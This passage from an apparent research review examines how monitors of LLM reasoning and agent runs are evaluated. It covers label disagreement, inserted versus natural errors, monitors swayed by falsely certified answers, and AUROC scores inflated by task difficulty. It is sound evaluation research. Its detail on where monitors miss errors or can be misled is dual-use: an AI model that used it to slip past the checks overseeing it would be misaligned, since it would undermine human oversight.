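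The 79.3% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because about 45% of the solutions contained an error and two annotators guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. The 51.4% covers only solutions where both sides named a step, and random choices would have matched 15.1% of the time. In the pilot, allowing a difference of one step raised agreement to 64.3%. The annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, so the final instructions have a rule for it.

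Uncertain labels lower the scores of good monitors. When the monitors weren't shown the answer, they named the labelled step in an average of 26.1% of the 107 faulty solutions. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the models and the final label all agreed on the step, they named it 38.2% of the time. Part of the difference is probably because people agree more readily on obvious errors, which are also easier for monitors to find.

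Annotators of agent runs also have trouble agreeing. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa between annotators of 0.57 on whether a run achieved its goal, but only 0.36 to 0.45 on whether its steps were reasonable. Fan and colleagues report a higher kappa of 0.767 for their step labels, with 89.1% raw agreement. But annotators can agree on most steps of a run and still disagree about which wrong step came first.

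Their annotators also saw labels suggested by three language models, which could have biased them towards the same answer. To check, Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 runs without the suggestions. The new labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps, so the suggestions had at most a modest effect.

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, asked three annotators to find the decisive error in each failed run. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.91 on customer-service runs and 0.67 on much longer coding runs. The 0.67 covers only 86 of the original 110 coding runs, because Qi and colleagues discarded 24 in which no two annotators chose the same step. Discarding ambiguous runs gives cleaner labels, but it also makes the test easier than what a monitor would have to do in practice.

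In a smaller sample, Qi and colleagues asked annotators to mark every error and say what became of it. Annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.538 on whether a step was an error and 0.378 on whether the error was repaired, persisted or had no later effect. According to the final labels, agents later repaired 61.9% of the non-decisive errors. A test set that labels only the decisive error would wrongly count a monitor's flag on any other error as a false alarm.

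*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the disagreements between expert labellers. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had led to a failure, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. Some differences came from expectations about method. For example, one expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts an attempt to write code. The paper ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, so a monitor can get credit for more than one reasonable answer.

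### Natural and inserted errors

Natural errors take a long time to label. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of work to label 200 mathematical solutions, or over two and a half hours each. If researchers insert an error themselves, they know where it is and can produce as many examples as they need.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid programmers to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. People who later rated reviews of the code agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests that the edits left no obvious marks. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find than natural bugs that people had already caught. But the natural bugs were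 a biased sample too, since each was easy enough for someone to have noticed.

Some questions are hard to study without inserted errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares how well people find errors in six formats of written reasoning. The comparison needs errors in matching solutions across the formats, and models can't be relied on to produce those naturally. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) damages the reasoning but keeps the correct answer, for example by deleting the last quarter of the reasoning. Because the answer is still correct, a monitor that rejects the result must have found fault with the reasoning. These edits provide many examples of flawed reasoning with a correct answer, which are scarce in natural data, although the deletion leaves a visible gap.

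Researchers who insert an error can also record which evidence a good diagnosis should use. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) put faults into working data systems and asked agents to trace a wrong figure back to its source. Because they knew the path from the fault to the figure, they could check whether an agent had inspected it. Seven commercial models found the source 48% of the time on average. In about 18% of those correct diagnoses, the model had inspected less than half of the relevant path. These diagnoses may have been lucky guesses, or the models may have found valid evidence elsewhere.

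The main danger is that inserting an error changes the text around it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined Who&When Pro, the collection of inserted errors on which DeFA scored 80.3%. In one group of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in all but one run, because of how the software resumed after the insertion. A rule that chose the last step with any reasoning therefore found the error in 99.7% of these runs without using the content of the text. A simple classifier that scored each step separately, based on its words, found the error in all 311. In another group, where the reasoning did not stop, the classifier found 95.2% of the errors.

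A monitor can identify these errors without comparing the agent's claims with earlier observations. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the faulty step. Models not trained on the labels lost at most nine points, so prompted monitors seem to depend much less on what follows the faulty step.

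The mixture of natural and inserted errors can even decide which monitor comes first. Xu and Gao also tested monitors on AFTraj, a set of 108 inserted and 55 natural failures:

| Monitor | All | Natural errors | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 30.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.1% |
| Word classifier that sees one turn | 50.3% | 20.0% | 65.7% |

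The probe came first overall, but it was much worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on natural errors. The type of task explains part of this pattern, since all the coding failures had inserted errors and most failures in agent tasks were natural. Among agent tasks alone, the gap between inserted and natural errors was smaller and could have been due to chance. In a further test on 468 agent failures, the wording of a turn again helped to identify inserted errors but not natural ones.

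Even realistic inserted errors may not prepare a model for natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to notice arithmetic mistakes by inserting mistakes into worked multiplications. Their method could reproduce at least 95% of the natural mistakes exactly. Yet Gemma 3 recognised 83% of inserted mistakes and only 20% of natural ones, while Qwen2.5 recognised 100% and 78%. The gap may be different for the larger models that people use as monitors, but a test set of inserted errors still needs at least some natural ones for comparison.

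### Monitors with and without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues gave their eight monitors the same solutions under four conditions:

- No answer: the monitor sees only the problem and the solution.
- Unverified answer: it also sees the reference answer, with a warning that this may be wrong.
- Certified answer: the prompt presents the reference answer as known to be correct, but warns that a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning.
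- Revision: the monitor first gives a verdict without the answer, then sees the certified answer and may change its mind.

The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the eight monitors.

| Condition | Balanced accuracy | Named the first false step |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| Unverified answer | 0.712 | 29.1% |
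| Certified answer | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Revision | 0.783 | 41.8% |

The certified answer appears to make the monitors much better, but a program that only compared each solution's answer with the certified one would score higher, even though it couldn't identify any faulty steps. It would flag all 83 solutions with wrong answers and none of the 24 in the critical set, for a recall of 83/107, or 0.776. It would raise no false alarms, so its specificity would be 1 and its balanced accuracy 0.888.

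The monitors' gain came from the same kind of comparison. On solutions with wrong answers, certification raised recall by 29.9 percentage points. On the critical set, recall fell by 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −19.6 to +3.0. This result gives no evidence that certification helped monitors find errors behind correct answers, and it is too imprecise to show that it made them worse at this.

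The revision condition tracked how monitors changed each verdict after seeing the answer. They flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the critical ones. They also withdrew some flags, including correct flags on critical solutions. Monitors sometimes change a verdict just because they are asked again, so Yeadon and colleagues ran a control in which monitors reconsidered without seeing the answer. Compared with that control, revealing the answer increased withdrawals by 41 percentage points on sound solutions and 19 points on critical ones.

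### Swapping in false answers

The results might have differed because solutions with wrong answers contain different kinds of errors from those in the critical set. Yeadon and colleagues therefore tested seven of the monitors by keeping each solution the same and changing only the answer that the prompt certified as correct.

The first experiment used 82 solutions with wrong answers and told monitors that each solution's wrong answer was certified as correct. The share of solutions that monitors flagged was 0.659 lower than when the true answer was certified. It was also 0.389 lower than when monitors saw no answer, so the false certificate did more harm than withholding the answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had correctly identified the faulty step without seeing an answer. Monitors passed the solution in only two of these cases when given the true certificate, but in 98 when given the false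 one.

The second experiment used 50 sound solutions. For each one, the prompt said that the correct answer was a wrong answer another model had given to the same question. This implied that the sound solution's answer was wrong, and the share of solutions the monitor flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 82.9% of the new flags, the monitor placed the error in a step of the reasoning, which it had earlier accepted, rather than in the conclusion.

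Strong monitors also flagged fewer errors when shown the false certificate. In the first experiment, Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer solutions when given no answer and 19.2% when given the false certificate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 84.1% and 26.8%.

A monitor can reasonably use an answer it has been told is correct, but it is a mistake to treat the resulting score as a measure of how well it reads reasoning. Some of the studies described earlier gave their monitors a reference answer, so part of the monitors' accuracy may come from comparing answers. A false certificate can also arise by accident if a model gives the same wrong answer as a faulty answer key. Yeadon and colleagues recommend testing monitors without the answer and reporting recall on the critical set separately.

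They also showed the monitors each solution one step at a time, without the answer or any later steps. Average balanced accuracy was 0.614, slightly below the 0.637 for whole solutions, and monitors identified the first false step in 19.6% of faulty solutions, down from 26.1%. In this condition a monitor can raise a false alarm at every step, so the drop may not be due only to hiding the rest of the solution.

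The evidence on natural errors behind correct answers is weak because it comes from only 24 solutions, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them. The people and models who labelled the solutions had the reference answer, so they may have missed subtle errors when the answer was correct. The evidence from the swapping experiments is stronger, because the first depends mainly on whether the answer was wrong, which is easy to check. The second would be weaker if some of the supposedly sound solutions contained errors that everyone had missed.

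These were also physics problems with one correct answer, and the solutions contained no tool calls or observations. An agent's log gives a monitor more to check, such as a directory listing or an error message, and an agent's task may have many acceptable results. Telling a monitor that the agent's unit tests had passed might influence it in the same way as a certified answer, but these experiments did not test that.

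## Scoring failure predictions when tasks differ in difficulty

Agents fail some tasks far more often than others, so a monitor that predicts failure during a run can score well by recognising hard tasks, even if it uses no information from the run. A monitor with the correct answer has a different shortcut, because it can flag wrong results without following the reasoning.

Knowing which tasks are hard helps a developer decide which ones to attempt and how much computing to spend on them. But someone watching a run wants to know whether that attempt is going wrong, and they can't tell from the task's difficulty.

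### Two tasks and twenty runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues for agents to fix. An agent attempted each task, both involving the web framework Django, ten times. It solved the first nine times and the second once.

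Now take a predictor that never reads a run. It gives every run the failure rate of its task, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one. The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run:

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Predictor's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
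| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong |

With each tie counted as half, the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.900. Within each task, though, all ten runs have the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.500, no better than chance.

A developer who used this predictor to stop every run that scored above 0.5 would stop all ten runs of the hard task, including the one that would have succeeded. The one failing run of the easy task would continue to the end.

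### Pooled and within-task AUROC

Pooled AUROC compares failed and successful runs from the whole test set. It is a weighted average of two parts:

A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

Here A_within is the AUROC over pairs from the same task, A_cross is the AUROC over pairs from different tasks, and w is the share of pairs from the same task. In the Django example, 18 of the 100 pairs come from the same task, so w is 0.18. The predictor ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, so A_cross is 0.988. With A_within at 0.5, the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.900.

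To compute A_within, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues take the AUROC of each task u, written A_u, and weight it by the task's number of pairs:

A_within = Σ (s_u × f_u × A_u) ÷ Σ (s_u × f_u)

where s_u and f_u are the task's successful and failed runs. A task with five of each counts for 25 pairs, and one with nine successes and one failure counts for nine. A task with only successes or only failures drops out. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives every problem the same weight instead. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tried equal weights, and their early results barely changed.

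In a large benchmark, w, the share of pairs that come from the same task, is tiny. If 500 tasks all had the same mix of successes and failures, w would be one in 500. It is usually lower, because agents always solve some tasks and never solve others. In one of the study's collections, w is 0.00068. Raising A_within there from 0.5 to a perfect 1, with A_cross unchanged, would add about 0.0003 to the pooled AUROC. A monitor that reads runs well should also rank cross-task pairs better, but we can't tell from the pooled AUROC whether a monitor succeeds by reading runs or by recognising tasks.

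Many benchmarks record only one run per task, so they have no same-task pairs. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows how misleading a score can be without such pairs, using models that solve mathematics problems. Bulut rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts from a model's activations, after four tokens, whether its answer will be correct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.849 when attempts at all problems were pooled, but 0.496 when Bulut compared attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect attempts. On a separate collection of 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1, a predictor that used only the results of other attempts at the same problem had an AUROC of 0.873.

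### Repeated attempts in four collections

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues looked for the same effect in agent runs. They needed data in which an agent had tried the same task several times, so they used four public collections. Three contain coding tasks, and the fourth, LiveClawBench, covers assistant tasks in ten domains.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Model–task combinations with both outcomes | Share of pairs from the same combination |
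|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | Three Llama 3 models | 926 | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 1,741 | 0.0034% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | 500 | 0.0088% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 5,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2 | 203 | 0.068% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 5,000 | 500 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 174 | – |

A pair counts as within-task only if the same model made both attempts, so more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind a pooled AUROC are between different combinations of model and task. In collections with a single model, these are comparisons between different tasks. In LiveClawBench they can also be between different models, but the choice of model matters little. A predictor given only each task's domain and difficulty level had a pooled AUROC of 0.826, while one given only the identity of the acting model had 0.568.

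One predictor never saw the current run but used the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task. On the pooled measure, it reached 0.945 on SWE-agent and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. It would not work on a new task, which has no other attempts. A predictor that used only the issue text and the repository's name reached about 0.6 on both. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a method by Ge and colleagues that used only properties of the tasks and reached a higher score, 0.841, on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks.

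The same pattern appears on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Predicting failure from the results of other attempts at the same task gave a median pooled AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent set-up.

On LiveClawBench, a task's history alone predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.894, while features of the complete current run alone reached 0.726. Adding the run features to the history raised the AUROC to 0.923, a gain of only 0.029.

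### What the predictors could read

The study tested several kinds of predictor. The researchers trained their own on simple features of a run, such as the number of turns, message lengths, error words, repeated actions and word frequencies. They also rebuilt the method from *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), which reduces each message to a type of activity, such as "search" or "edit", and looks for unusual sequences. They took a released set of features, mostly counts, timings and word statistics, from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They also trained linear probes on the activations of the two models in Latent Programming Horizons.

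| Predictor | Point in the run | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features, SWE-agent | 2 to 5 turns | 0.52–0.54 |
| Simple features, SWE-rebench | 2 to 20 turns | 0.49–0.50 |
| Activity sequences (Cho and colleagues), SWE-agent | 1 turn | 0.51 |
| EarlyEval features, SWE-rebench | Up to 5 steps | 0.45–0.52 |
| Probes on activations | 1 to 10 turns | 0.51 on average |

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) released a monitor that looks for departures from normal runs. It did no better, with a pooled AUROC on SWE-rebench between 0.44 and 0.55 for the first thirty steps.

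The probe result conflicts with the claim in *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) that its probes predict failure from the first round of interaction. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that such early predictions may reflect task difficulty. Their own probes could identify the code repository almost perfectly, so the activations did contain information about the task.

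None of these predictors was a strong language model reading the agent's full reasoning, which limits what the study shows about the kind of monitor described in earlier sections. Word frequencies can be used to detect that an error message appeared, but not that an agent greeted Alex in a conversation with Mike Chen. Shi and colleagues considered using a language model as the judge but decided that calling it at every step would cost too much.

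Other studies don't settle how well a strong reader would do. In *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), six commercial models estimated the chance that coding runs would fail. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 0.747. But the models read only the three most recent steps, heavily shortened, and the agent had run each task only once, so the score includes no comparisons between runs of the same task.

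*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.433 for a language-model judge on τ-bench customer-service runs. The judge labeled nearly every run a failure. Success in that benchmark depends on the final state of a database, which the transcript often doesn't show, so a better judge might also have struggled.

The most encouraging result comes from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which holds the task fixed by inserting faults into correct runs and comparing each faulty run with its original. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, but it flagged the sound runs just as often because its input was the same for both. When told to check each step, the model flagged every fault of these types and none of 100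 sound runs. The runs came from a simple scripted support desk and the faults were artificial, so the result is stronger evidence that a model can tell faulty runs from sound ones on the same task than of how often it would do so in real work.

### Stronger signals later in a run

On SWE-agent, the simple features became more informative as the runs went on:

| Turns elapsed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
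|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Some runs end before the later checkpoints, which could distort the trend. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

The rise depended on the agent. On SWE-rebench, with a stronger model, within-task AUROC stayed near 0.5 even after twenty turns. Among the 17 models in LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Weaker agents' failures may be easier to recognise because they more often involve loops and repeated errors, but the models also differ in other ways, and the study doesn't establish a cause.

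Early steps may also contain little for a monitor to find. In the Terminal-Bench failures described earlier, the median decisive error came at step 7, so a monitor that reads only the first five turns will often stop before the error. The outcome of some runs may also still be undecided at that stage. Bulut had small models continue repeatedly from the same partial solutions. Of the 148 cases with mixed results in the first four attempts, 55 still had between three and five successes after eight attempts. No monitor could reliably predict the outcome of a single attempt from one of those 55 partial solutions.

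The researchers could have missed a small early signal. For the probes on Laguna-XS.2, they calculate that they could rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not one of 0.53.

Within-task AUROC leaves out tasks that the agent always fails. If an agent fails all ten attempts at a task because it misreads the same instruction, a monitor that noticed the misreading would be very useful, but those attempts would add nothing to its score. In SWE-agent, SWE-rebench and LiveClawBench, more than 70% of the model–task combinations had only one outcome, either all passes or all failures. Within-task AUROC tests how well a monitor predicts which attempts will fail, so a monitor that looks for errors also needs to be tested against labelled errors.

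### When stopping a run early pays

Stopping a run early saves tokens but loses a solved task if the run would have succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this trade-off by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each turn, a policy chose a task, drew one of its recorded runs at random, and deducted that run's tokens from the budget. The score was the number of different tasks solved before the budget ran out.

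Choosing tasks well made a large difference. With a budget of two million tokens on the Qwen3.6 runs, taking the tasks in rotation solved 53. A policy that favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token, using another model's results as a starting point, solved 162, and a policy given the true success rates solved 173. All the policies that considered token use were given each task's average in advance, which a developer with new tasks would not have.

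The researchers then combined the task-choosing policy with a monitor based on Cho and colleagues' method, which could stop runs after five turns. On the Laguna-XS.2 runs, the agent solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks with both than with the policy alone, depending on the budget, a difference that could be due to chance. With the monitor alone, it solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than with the policy alone.

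The study simulated monitors with different levels of within-task AUROC to find out how good a monitor would have to be. Stopping runs began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens and about 0.93 with five million. If the monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks, the AUROC needed was 0.90 to 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of two to ten million tokens, though it did with 25 million. The early monitors in the study scored only 0.50 to 0.55.

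These thresholds apply to one use of a monitor, stopping runs to save tokens when another task is waiting. A monitor that asks a person to look at a run involves different trade-offs. The measured savings also depend on the baseline. Liang and colleagues report savings from a monitor with a pooled AUROC of only about 0.62, but they compare it with running every task to the end, not with choosing tasks better.

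### Checkpoints and final length

A fair test gives the monitor only information that would be available during a live run. Some studies break this rule by showing the monitor a fixed fraction of each run, such as the first 25%. The monitor then reads five turns of a 20-turn run and 20 turns of an 80-turn run, and it can calculate the final length by multiplying the number of turns by four. Failed runs are often longer, so the final length helps predict the outcome, but it is unknown while the agent is still working.

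Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this leak using their version of Cho and colleagues' method. The method's AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% checkpoint and 0.566 at a fixed number of turns that provided about as much text. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614. A checkpoint after a set number of turns or tokens, or at a fraction of a step limit fixed in advance, avoids the leak.

Even a legitimate measure of length can inflate a pooled score. On the Laguna-XS.2 runs, a predictor given only the number of turns and tokens so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every checkpoint, but its within-task AUROC was about 0.50, which is chance level.

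### Probabilities that keep their meaning

A developer who wants to call in a person whenever an agent's chance of success falls below 30% needs a calibrated monitor. About 30% of the runs the monitor scores at 30% should succeed, whether it scores them after five turns or after fifty.

AUROC can't test calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Success estimates of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 for three runs give the same AUROC as 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose scoring the estimate at every step and taking a weighted average:

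score = Σ w_t × S(F_t, Y)

Here F_t is the estimated chance of success at step t, Y is the final outcome, and the weights w_t add up to 1. In their main version, S is ln F_t if the run succeeds and ln(1 − F_t) if it fails, and early steps have more weight. For a run of three steps, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the run fails after estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is

½ ln 0.1 + ⅓ ln 0.4 + ⅙ ln 0.8 = −1.49.

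Estimates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 would have scored −0.55, which is better because the estimated chance of success was lower at the start. A monitor gets the best expected score by reporting the true chance of success at every step.

Raghu and colleagues tried this on 201 runs in which the agent stated its own confidence, almost always at 0.90 or higher. Rescaling these numbers to fit the actual results made them more realistic and improved the score by 5.67 points, but changed the AUROC by only 0.010. The rescaled estimates were still barely better than predicting the average success rate for every run.

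A monitor calibrated on one agent can also be wrong about another. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) applied a predictor like EarlyEval to agents that were not in the predictor's training data. Calibration was similar for most pairs of agents. But the predictor's confidence in success was persistently about 14 percentage points too high for GPT-5 mini, and its confidence in failure was about 11 points too high for Claude Opus 4.6. Dubey reports a more extreme case, in which a monitor calibrated on one model raised false alarms on 75% of another model's sound runs.

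Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If each check has a 2% chance of flagging a sound run, and the checks are independent, ten checks will flag 1 − 0.98¹⁰ of sound runs, or about 18%. Liang and colleagues therefore set their threshold using each successful run's highest score across all checks. The threshold still didn't carry over between benchmarks. With nearly the same AUROC on both, their monitor stopped 1.0% of the successful runs on SWE-bench Verified and 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro, where runs were longer.

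### How many alarms are right

Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs fail, and a monitor has a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. It flags 80 of the 100 failing runs and 90 of the 900 successful runs, so 80 of its 170 alarms, or 47%, are correct.

A failure rate of 10% is also the rate of the easy Django task. The hard task failed 90% of the time, and the same monitor would do very differently there:

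| Failing runs out of 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 900 | 720 | 10 | 99% |

A developer who sees an alarm on the hard task can be nearly certain that the run will fail, but could have been fairly certain without a monitor. An alarm on the easy task is much more informative because it raises the chance of failure from 10% to 47%, although more than half of the alarms on that task are wrong.

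The effect also appears in real tests. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) set a monitor so that it would wrongly stop about 5% of successful coding runs. For an agent that failed about half of its tasks, 88% of the alarms were right. For an agent that failed a third, the figure fell to 76%, partly because recall was also slightly lower.

### Time left to act

A correct alarm can still come too late to save a run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from different steps of failed runs to estimate the chance of success from each step. These estimates can reveal the point after which a run can no longer be saved. An alarm before that point may help save the run, but a later one can only prevent the wasted work of finishing it.

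In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang and colleagues compared their monitor with a rule that used only the number of steps. For one agent, both methods caught 34.7% of failing runs, and 88.2% of each method's alarms were correct. But the monitor saved 15.7% of all tokens, while the step rule saved 10.9% because it raised its alarms later.

In one analysis of coding runs by Liang and colleagues, stopping a run at a correct alarm saved a median of 64.5% of its cost. That median is based on only eight correct alarms, and three of them accounted for about two-thirds of the savings.

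## Predicting failure before a run ends

A warning helps most while the run can still succeed, but a monitor has the least evidence at that point. Researchers have looked for early signs of failure in the partial log, the agent's uncertainty and its model's activations.

| Source of the warning | What goes in | How the score is computed |
|---|---|---|
| A second model | The task and the log so far | The model judges whether the run has gone wrong |
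| The agent's uncertainty | The agent's confidence rating, or the probabilities of the tokens it generated | The rating itself, or a formula applied to the probabilities |
| Internal activations | Numbers from inside the agent's model | A small classifier trained on earlier runs with known outcomes |

Anyone with the log can have a second model read it, but reading activations requires access to the agent model's internals, which customers of a commercial provider usually don't have.

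### A second model reading the log

Zhao and colleagues tested a live monitor on the Terminal-Bench runs in which they had already marked the point of lock-in, after which the agent never recovered. They cut 300 failed and 300 successful runs short at various points to get 2,659 prefixes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each prefix without knowing the outcome and judged whether the run had already passed lock-in. In one condition it had only the task's name, and in the other it also had the task's core requirements.

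| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Failed runs flagged before lock-in | 3.7–8.7% |
| Overall recall, task name only | 18.2% |
| Overall recall, with requirements | 28.8% |
| False-alarm rate on early prefixes of successful runs | 2–3% |
| Share of flags on runs that had locked in | 82% |
| Median warning time before lock-in | 0 steps |

The monitor gave no advance warning partly because of the question it was asked. A flag before lock-in counted as a wrong answer, so even a perfect monitor would have had a warning time of zero. The test doesn't show how often Claude would have found the decisive error if it had been told to look for one. The low recall is stronger evidence against the monitor. Even with the requirements, it missed about seven in ten of the cases it should have flagged.

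Recall also depended on the kind of error:

| Cause of the failure | Recall, task name only | Recall, with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Environment blocker | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Capability gap | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |

An external obstacle usually shows in the log whatever the task is, but an agent that ignores a requirement can seem to be working normally to a reader who doesn't know the requirement. Giving a monitor the full task description is therefore an easy way to improve its predictions.

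Zhao and colleagues also considered whether the monitor was just guessing that hard-looking tasks would fail. They ruled this out because false alarms stayed at 2–3%. This is only a partial check, because few successful runs come from hard tasks, so a monitor that guessed this way would also raise few false alarms.

A flag after lock-in can still save steps, because only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In another 24%, the agent spent most of the remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. Those runs continued for a median of 21 more steps and accounted for 39% of all steps taken after lock-in. Successful recovery attempts took a median of five steps and failed attempts took 12, so a monitor could also treat a long attempt as a warning sign.

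Other live monitors learn from labelled runs. Wang and colleagues built one for coding agents that reads the task, the last eight steps and the latest code change, and raises no alarms during the opening steps. Dubey lists two more. AgentForesight is a 7-billion-parameter model that checks the run so far after each step. PrefixGuard learns from the outcomes of past runs and needs no language model while the agent is working.

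### The agent's own uncertainty

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and reading pages. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to one trillion parameters, attempted 646 questions eight times each. The questions came from BrowseComp (a test that requires persistent browsing), its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and Humanity's Last Exam.

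At every step, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also computed four measures from the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. One was perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens in the step. If a step had two tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity would be 4, meaning the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Another measure used only the least likely token, and the other two used entropy, which also accounts for the tokens the model could have chosen but didn't.

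At completion, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through a run, no signal averaged above 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest rating raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

A rule that flagged every run with confidence below 80 at the halfway point would have caught 62% of the failing runs, and 68% of its flags would have been right. But 62% of all runs failed, so flagging runs at random would have been right about 62% of the time. At completion, 95% of the same rule's flags would have been right, but it would have caught only 46% of the failures.

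The wording of the question could have weakened the early ratings. In the main experiment, the agent rated how likely its next action was to return useful information. An agent can be right about that and still fail the task. Li and colleagues therefore tried two other methods that asked about the final answer, one of them in a separate call to the model. For the model they tested on the two browsing benchmarks, predictions were again weak early in the run and improved sharply at the end.

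The 0.85 also compares runs of different questions, so some of it may reflect how hard the questions are. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, final confidence had an AUROC of 0.915. The share of different answers among the eight attempts at a question came fairly close, with an AUROC of 0.837, even though it is the same for all eight attempts and so can't distinguish one from another.

An outside reader gave better early warnings than the agent did. Li and colleagues had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read prefixes of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and look for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches:

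| Share of the run completed | AUROC, agent's confidence | AUROC, outside reader |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.622 |
| 50% | 0.560 | 0.680 |
| 90% | 0.701 | 0.767 |
| 100% | 0.933 | 0.806 |

Harder questions probably cause more failed searches, so the reader's advantage may also come partly from recognising hard questions. A live monitor would also be unable to detect when a run was halfway through.

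### Frequent changes of search direction

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to what they call path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another, so a low rating may apply to a line of search the agent is about to drop.

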